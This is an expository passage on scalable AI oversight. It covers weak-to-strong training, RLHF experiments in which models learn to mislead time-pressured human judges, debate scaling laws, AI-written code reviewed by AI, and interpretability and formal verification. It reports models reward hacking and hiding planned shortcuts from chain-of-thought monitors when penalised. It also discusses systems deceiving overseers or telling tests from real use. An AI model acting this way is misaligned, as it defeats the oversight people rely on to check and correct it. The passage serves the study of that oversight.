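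This shows that a weak teacher can draw out abilities that a strong model already has. It is less useful as verification, because the teacher still can't tell which of the strong model's answers are right. A strong model might also learn to predict its teacher's mistakes, and a teacher who couldn't see those mistakes would approve of the result.

In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model called CriticGPT to point out faults in code that another model had written. Paid human reviewers acted as judges, and they found more faults with CriticGPT than without it. But according to Jain and colleagues, reviewers with CriticGPT did no better overall than CriticGPT alone. CriticGPT also reported some faults that did not exist, and the reviewers filtered out a number of these.

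### When training rewards approval

Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve of. If people can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, RLHF may teach a model to be convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on two tasks.

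Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged answers to questions about long texts, which they could read but for only three minutes. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The time limits created most of the gap between the judges and the models, because the models were small and people without a limit would probably have caught many of the mistakes. The baseline was the same model before RLHF.

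| Task | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after RLHF than before. People seemed to try at least as hard, since they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented or selective quotations and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the students' few simple tests.

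In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind this experiment. During training, the code cut the texts so short that the model could not have answered 86% to 88% of the questions from what remained. It also didn't give the texts to the program that assigned rewards. The model therefore couldn't learn to be right, which left little for it to learn except how to sound right.

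They repeated the training for the second row of the table, this time using complete texts and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was gaining rewards at the expense of correct answers. When they cut the texts again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but rewards no longer rose while accuracy fell. The missing text therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

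Wen's team replied, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, that many developers also cut long texts, and that hiding the text from the reward program simulates people who don't have time to check it. The second point is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the model itself shouldn't have the text. The original paper had also described its methods as standard.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human judges or retrain the programming model. In the programming task, the code had cut short about a third of the problems, a less severe fault. So the experiment still shows that people under time pressure approve more wrong answers from a model that has learned to sound right, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues accept that training for approval gives models a reason to mislead people. Kenton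 and colleagues' baseline shows the same thing with an AI judge, in training without these faults.

### How success depends on the gap

If weaker judges can oversee somewhat stronger systems, the next question is what happens as the gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used ratings like those of chess players to study this. Each model gets one rating for how well it oversees and another for how well it defeats oversight. If the overseer's rating is *O* and the system's is *S*, the overseer's chance of success is

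1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*S* − *O*)/400)).

With equal ratings, the overseer succeeds half the time. If the system's rating is 400 points higher, the overseer succeeds one time in eleven.

A third rating measures each model's general ability, based on how often users of a public website prefer its answers to those of other models. Engels and colleagues compare general ability with skill in a particular game. They expect skill to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rise steadily, and level off once it plays about as well as possible.

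In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a third model judged them. The judge's rating rose with its general ability on three of the four question sets, while the debaters' ratings barely changed with theirs. A debater that argues better also tends to face an opponent that argues better, so the two improvements may cancel out. If so, a judge's success would depend much more on its own ability than on the debaters'.

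Engels and colleagues also analysed a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Each gap in ability is smaller, but every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. In their model, a chain helps most in games where an overseer can usually beat an equally able system. If the system has the advantage even at equal ability, adding steps seems only to make failure more likely.

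For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimate that debate with the best number of steps succeeds 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin. By the formula, 51.7% corresponds to a lead of only about 12 points for the judge. To reach the same rate with two steps, each step would have to succeed about 72% of the time (0.72 × 0.72 ≈ 0.52), which requires a lead of about 163 points at each step. Dividing the gap in two is therefore worthwhile only if it makes each judgement much easier.

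In debate, the first judge in a chain is the same weak model as before. If weaker debaters are about as hard to judge as strong ones, the first step may be hardly easier than the whole task.

These estimates are rough. Engels and colleagues tested models that are now old and were within 274 points of each other, so a gap of 400 is an extrapolation, and each set contained only 20 questions. The calculation also treats steps as independent, but a system that deceived its overseer at one step would become the trusted overseer at the next, and might approve a system it should reject.

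### How far these experiments reach

Hiding a text from the judge is a convenient way to create a gap between judge and debater, but it makes the judge less informed rather than less intelligent. A judge who hasn't read a story can't say whether a character stole a watch, but one quotation may answer the question, and the judge will understand it as well as the debater does. A judge asked whether a reactor design is safe may have every page of the design and still not follow the argument.

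Carro and colleagues did not hide information from their judges, but these judges also mostly lacked facts. For example, someone who has never heard of supersonic airliners needs only a sentence to understand that they existed. Elasky and colleagues came closer to testing a gap in intelligence, since Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight. But these puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, because a judge can test a proposed rule on the example grids. None of the experiments described here tested the situation that worries Yudkowsky, in which judges have all the information but still cannot follow a long argument.

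Average accuracy can also be misleading if a system is trying to get a false claim approved. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one false argument in ten. If a system submits ten different arguments for the same false claim, and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A system that can predict the judge's mistakes may need only one attempt. The judge could reduce this risk by remembering failed attempts, but in training a model usually gets thousands of attempts with a judge that doesn't remember the earlier ones.

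Most of the stronger models in these experiments argued for false answers only because researchers told them to or rewarded them for it. Kenton and colleagues prompted their model to behave badly, and training with debate still made it more accurate. This is a mild test, because a system with its own aims might hide them during training. Engels and colleagues did not test debaters that cooperate against the judge.

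Finally, these experiments mostly depend on questions with known answers, but formal mathematics offers a partial way around this. Researchers could have AI systems argue in ordinary prose for and against unproved conjectures, ask people to judge the arguments, and score the judgments once a proof assistant has settled some of the conjectures. This would work only for claims that can be specified exactly, but it would test human judges across a much larger gap in ability than any of the experiments so far, because no person could answer the questions at the time.

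## What can be checked in today's AI systems

In most experiments on oversight, the researchers know the right answers and can count the judge's mistakes, but AI companies rarely have such answers when they use models to write software or do research. They have to decide how much of that work people will read and which tests of a model to trust.

### More code than people can read

Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to its code base in September 2026. Average daily output per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). An engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now be responsible for 4,500, which would take twelve and a half hours to read at ten seconds a line.

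Google DeepMind's figures from October measure something different from Anthropic's 90%. AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code too, but about 88% of changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise finds that AI has automated some parts of AI research but that humans remain involved. If an engineer describes a change and a model writes all of it, the change could count towards both Anthropic's 90% and Google's 88%. Neither figure measures how much of the code anyone read.

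Code review was already a bottleneck at Anthropic in March 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16% of code changes got substantive review comments before the company added AI reviewers, and 54% did afterward. Some of the changes that got no such comments before presumably needed none, but such a large increase suggests that human reviewers had been missing a lot.

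Claude Code, the company's programming tool, now has a more elaborate process. Addy Osmani, Morgan Westlee Lunt and Qing Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describe what happens to a typical change:

1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change without having seen the earlier work.
2. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each reported bug is real. A separate review covers security.
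3. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. Some parts of the code always need a person.
4. Anthropic's staff use the new version before customers do, and the team can quickly switch a change off or undo it.

The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author, as long as faults don't become more common. Between June and September, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that the process catches the faults people notice at least as well as before. It is weaker evidence about faults people don't notice, because a change with an undiscovered security hole counts as a success. The total number of undone changes also matters to users, and it would have risen by 20% if accepted changes had exactly doubled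 and the share undone had fallen by exactly 40%.

*Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), by the developer who blogs as paddo, points out that every automated reviewer in this process is Claude. In paddo's own logs, a different company's model or other second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. These are one person's projects, and another copy of Claude might have found some of the same bugs on a second look. Still, 57% is high enough that a company with Anthropic's resources should probably run the comparison itself. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* reports a similar worry from Christian Catalini of MIT and two other economists, that if two AI systems share the same assumptions, one may repeat the other's errors and leave a company falsely confident.

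### Who still understands the code

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program. The same was true of most large programs before AI. More unusually, one change went through over fifty rounds of review overnight, and probably nobody followed them as they happened.

A group can understand a program that no single member fully understands, but only if each part has a member who knows it. Programmers used to spread this knowledge by reading each other's work, and Osmani, Lunt and Wang list spreading knowledge as one of the two purposes of code review. If Claude writes a part and copies of Claude review it, there may be nobody in the group who knows it. The program could then have fewer faults than before even though the group understands less of it.

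People may get worse at checking AI systems' work over time. Catalini calls one cause the "missing junior loop", in which AI is taking over the entry-level jobs where people learn to check work. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's steps stop paying attention to them. They also warn that if developers train later models on people's approvals, careless approvals will reinforce bad work.

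A person who signs off on a change may therefore not be overseeing it in any useful sense. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers need enough understanding to recognise when to step in and enough control to do so. If an organisation gives people responsibility without this control, humans only appear to be in charge.

Researchers who work with AI have the same problem with ideas that programmers have with code. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, point out that an unchecked claim does little harm while everyone treats it as unchecked, but that once somebody designs an experiment around it, a later correction affects everything that depends on it. They call the outstanding checks *verification debt*. Since nobody can check everything, they suggest that researchers stop before each important decision and either check the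 claims it depends on or openly accept the risk. This seems sensible, though a busy team could accept the risk every time.

### Why abilities are getting harder to measure

A company that can't read all of a model's work might still test the model and trust it on tasks like those it passes. The evaluator METR gives models tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is how long those people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

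Measurement gets harder at this pace. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, which would bring it to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. To time three people on each of 50 tasks of that length, an evaluator would have to pay for about 20 years of skilled work, and the models would have improved again before the results were ready.

The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with answers that METR can check. Much of the work people want from AI has no such answers, so somebody has to judge it by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI did this for six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and had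 trouble identifying which findings mattered.

Epoch AI reports that two of these models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, score about the same on its index of standard benchmarks. But when people graded the models on work that an organisation actually wanted done, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. Although one organisation's standards may not suit others, the gap is large enough to suggest that benchmark scores are a poor substitute for reading the work.

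Graders can't simply hand this job to AI either, since Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. In September, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research and development Claude leads (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so the same bias could affect it. The bias may be small in this case, but people would need to rate a sample of the same work to find out.

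### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text can reveal things that are missing from the final answer. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, describes a reasoning model that often wrote down its plan to cheat on a task before carrying it out. GPT-4o, an ordinary model given simple instructions, read these plans and was very effective at spotting the cheating. So a less advanced model can help oversee a more advanced one, at least while the latter writes down its plans.

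Developers can weaken this advantage by accident. Google found that in a small training run, separate from its product training, it had let the program that assigned rewards see the model's reasoning. The model could therefore lose reward for mentioning a shortcut as well as for taking one. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

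Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some period at the start, and 126 in a similar period at the end. These percentages then give the following numbers:

| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Cheating rose by a quarter, but the number of shortcuts that the model mentioned fell by a tenth, so counting only those would wrongly suggest that cheating had declined. In a comparable run in which the reward program could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google's result comes from one small run, but OpenAI's researchers had already seen models hide their intentions under similar pressure. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google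 gives the result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

A model that can control what it writes in its reasoning might also hide that reasoning without any such penalty. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have more of this control than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because evaluators can only look for abilities they have thought of, and no test for this important one existed yet.

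### Looking inside the network

A chain of thought can also be wrong even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

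To find this out, Lindsey and colleagues had to look at the network itself. They replaced parts of it with a simpler imitation made of *features*, patterns of activity that people can often name. They could then test an explanation by changing a feature, which is comprehension in the sense used here. For example, when given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

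In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic estimated that their method for tracing a model's internal steps gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead measured how much a model's performance dropped when it relied on a description of its internal activity. They described part of GPT-4's activity with 16 million features, then ran the model on that description instead of the original activity. Its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Many of GPT-4's abilities evidently depended on details that the features left out.

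These figures are for models far weaker than today's, and newer methods may explain more. But even a much higher figure would not rule out rare dangerous behaviour. If a model behaves dangerously on one prompt in a million, an explanation that leaves out this behaviour can still account for 99.9999% of what the model does. To rule it out, researchers need to know what is in the unexplained part.

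### The case for formal guarantees

Tests cover only some inputs, and interpretability so far explains only some behaviour. A proof could in principle cover everything. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that proof is the only way to keep very capable AI under control. Their plan is roughly this:

1. Developers train a neural network in the usual way.
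2. AI systems study the network and rewrite what it has learned as ordinary code.
3. AI systems prove that the code meets a specification written by people.
4. Computers refuse to run any code that arrives without a valid proof.

The plan is attractive because people would not have to outwit a superintelligent system. Such a system can't do what is mathematically impossible, and a small program like Lean's kernel can check the proof. But the second step requires far more than interpretability researchers have achieved. If much of what a network has learned has no short description, the code might be as hard to work with as the network.

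David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) proposed a more flexible scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It uses a *world model* to describe mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification to define which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a probability instead of a certainty.

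For an insulin pump, for example, the world model would be a set of equations for how insulin, food and exercise change the patient's blood sugar. The specification might be that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar is below one in a million per day. The verifier would then prove that the pump's program keeps to this limit for every patient the equations describe. If the equations leave out a drug that makes some patients more sensitive to insulin, the pump could endanger those patients even though the proof is valid.

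Andrew Dickson bases his critique in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) on this kind of gap. He points out that people prove things about symbols, while the harm they want to prevent happens in the physical world. For the threats that worry them most, such as an AI system that designs a new disease, they would need an accurate model of human biology and detailed data about the people at risk, and they have neither. He adds that a proof about a machine stops being useful if someone alters the machine, so people would have to keep inspecting the hardware.

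Supporters can fairly reply that engineers use imperfect models all the time. A bridge designer doesn't simulate every atom, but adds a margin for what the model leaves out. Margins work well for bridges because the wind doesn't blow harder where the margin is smaller, but a very capable AI system that was trying to get around its restrictions might look for the places where the margin is smallest.

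Since 2024, AI agents have made proving things about software much less work, as the verified libraries and operating systems described earlier show. This removes the most obvious practical obstacle to both plans. It does little to answer Dickson's main objections, which were not about how much work proofs take. For example, an agent that can prove any true theorem about the insulin pump still can't prove that the equations include every drug.

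### Writing down what "safe" means

Even with a perfect world model, somebody would have to write the specification. Mathematicians agree on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, although it remains unproved. Nobody has a comparable statement for "this AI system is safe", and even starting to write one is surprisingly hard.

Suppose the specification forbids the system from doing anything that raises a person's risk of death. A medical system could then never recommend surgery, since every operation carries some risk. The author could change the specification to forbid only actions that raise the risk overall, compared with doing nothing. The verifier would then need to know what would have happened to each patient without the operation. The new version would also allow the system to deceive patients into having an operation they don't want, if it makes them live longer. The author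 can also forbid deception, but then has to define it and decide whether a doctor's tactful silence counts.

A system that does nothing passes both versions of the specification, so its author must also say how useful the system has to be. Each addition fixes one problem but gives people more to read and misunderstand. Mistakes that make a specification too strict tend to show up quickly, because they stop the system from doing useful work. Mistakes that make it too weak are more dangerous, as in mathematics.

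People also disagree about what the specification should say, and more computing power or cleverer proof methods won't settle that. Two mathematicians with different politics can agree on what a prime number is but may disagree on whether an AI system should help somebody write a misleading but legal advertisement.

### What people can state and prove

Much narrower properties can be checked, including some that concern the network itself. For example, a tiny network in a hypothetical car takes two sensor readings, *a* and *b*, and the car brakes if the network's output is above zero. The network calculates *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, replaces either result with 0 if it is negative, and subtracts the second result from the first. The specification requires the car to brake whenever *a* is between 1 and 3 and *b* is between 0.5 and 1. There are infinitely many such readings, so nobody can test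 them all.

A verifier can instead work with whole ranges of readings:

1. Over the full range, *a* + *b* is at least 1.5 and *a* − *b* is at most 2.5. The output is therefore at least 1.5 − 2.5 = −1. This doesn't prove that the car brakes.
2. The method was too cautious, because it combined the smallest *a* in one calculation with the largest *a* in the other. The verifier therefore cuts the range of *a* into ten slices, each 0.2 wide.
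3. In the slice from 1.8 to 2, *a* + *b* is at least 2.3 and *a* − *b* is at most 1.5, so the output is at least 0.8. The other nine slices give the same result. The car always brakes.

Two inputs and ten slices are easy to check, but if a network had 100 inputs and the verifier had to cut each into ten slices, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Better methods avoid much of this work, but the problem remains hard in general. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They also verified useful properties of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with 300 internal units. For example, they showed that most of these networks never report that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

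This worked because each input was a quantity such as a distance or a speed, so engineers could specify the situations they meant as ranges of numbers. A language model's input is text, and no range of numbers includes every request for help with a weapon while excluding every history student's question about weapons.

It is often more practical to prove something about the ordinary software around a language model than about the model itself. Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a company. A separate program holds the bank password and makes a payment only if it is under $100 or a manager has signed for it. Engineers can prove, without understanding the agent, that the program follows this rule whatever the agent requests, much as the seL4 team proved what its kernel allows.

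The agent could still make a thousand payments of $99. The engineers can prevent that by adding a daily limit to the specification and redoing the proof. It is harder to stop the agent from persuading the manager to sign for something foolish, because the manager isn't part of the program. Such proofs protect well against what an agent does through the software, but much less well against what it gets people to do.

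### Whether tests and AI help are enough

Since nobody can prove that a whole AI system is safe, developers rely mostly on tests and on help from other models. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks this will be inadequate for systems far more capable than people. He argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that companies grow AI systems by training enormous networks and have given up on understanding how minds work.

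For Soares, understanding a trained network would mean writing small programs by hand that do part of what the network does, or predicting its strange failures before anyone had seen them. Several teams with this ability would then compare their theories. Without that, he thinks, officials deciding which companies may go ahead will hear one team boast that its AI rarely says bad words and another that its AI failed a test of deception, and they will have no way to tell which plans would work.

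He also doubts that laboratory results will carry over to the real world. Suppose someone tests whether Bob would be a safe dictator by making him pretend dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople can still remove him, and he has never commanded a real army, so his good behaviour in the town is weak evidence of what he would do with one.

A commenter on the essay replies that engineers have often learned by testing. The Wright brothers started from the published science of flight, found much of it wrong, and collected their own data with gliders. They worked out how to steer fairly quickly once their gliders flew well enough to practise on. The commenter argues that people learn to control a technology by working with versions that nearly work, and that AI researchers now have far better systems to study than they did when AI was more of a science.

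This is a good answer to the claim that theory has to come first, because the published theory would have misled the brothers if they hadn't tested it. It is a weaker answer to the story about Bob, because the brothers could crash a glider and build another, and because a wing behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. An AI system may be able to tell a test from real use.

AI models can help with some of this by searching for flaws in other models' work, writing proofs and reading more reasoning than people have time for. Soares expected AI to speed up the development of more capable systems long before it could help make them safe, but so far it has done some of both. An AI assistant's help is most reliable when people can easily confirm its findings, such as a bug that crashes a program. Its opinion that a new model has good intentions is much harder to confirm, and the assistant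 may share the new model's faults.

How much understanding people need also depends on whether they can undo a mistake. The Claude Code team can let a classifier approve a low-risk change because somebody can reverse it soon after if it causes trouble. Soares's standard would be far too strict for a change like that. It is much more reasonable for a system that could copy itself to computers its makers don't control, because they couldn't undo the copying.
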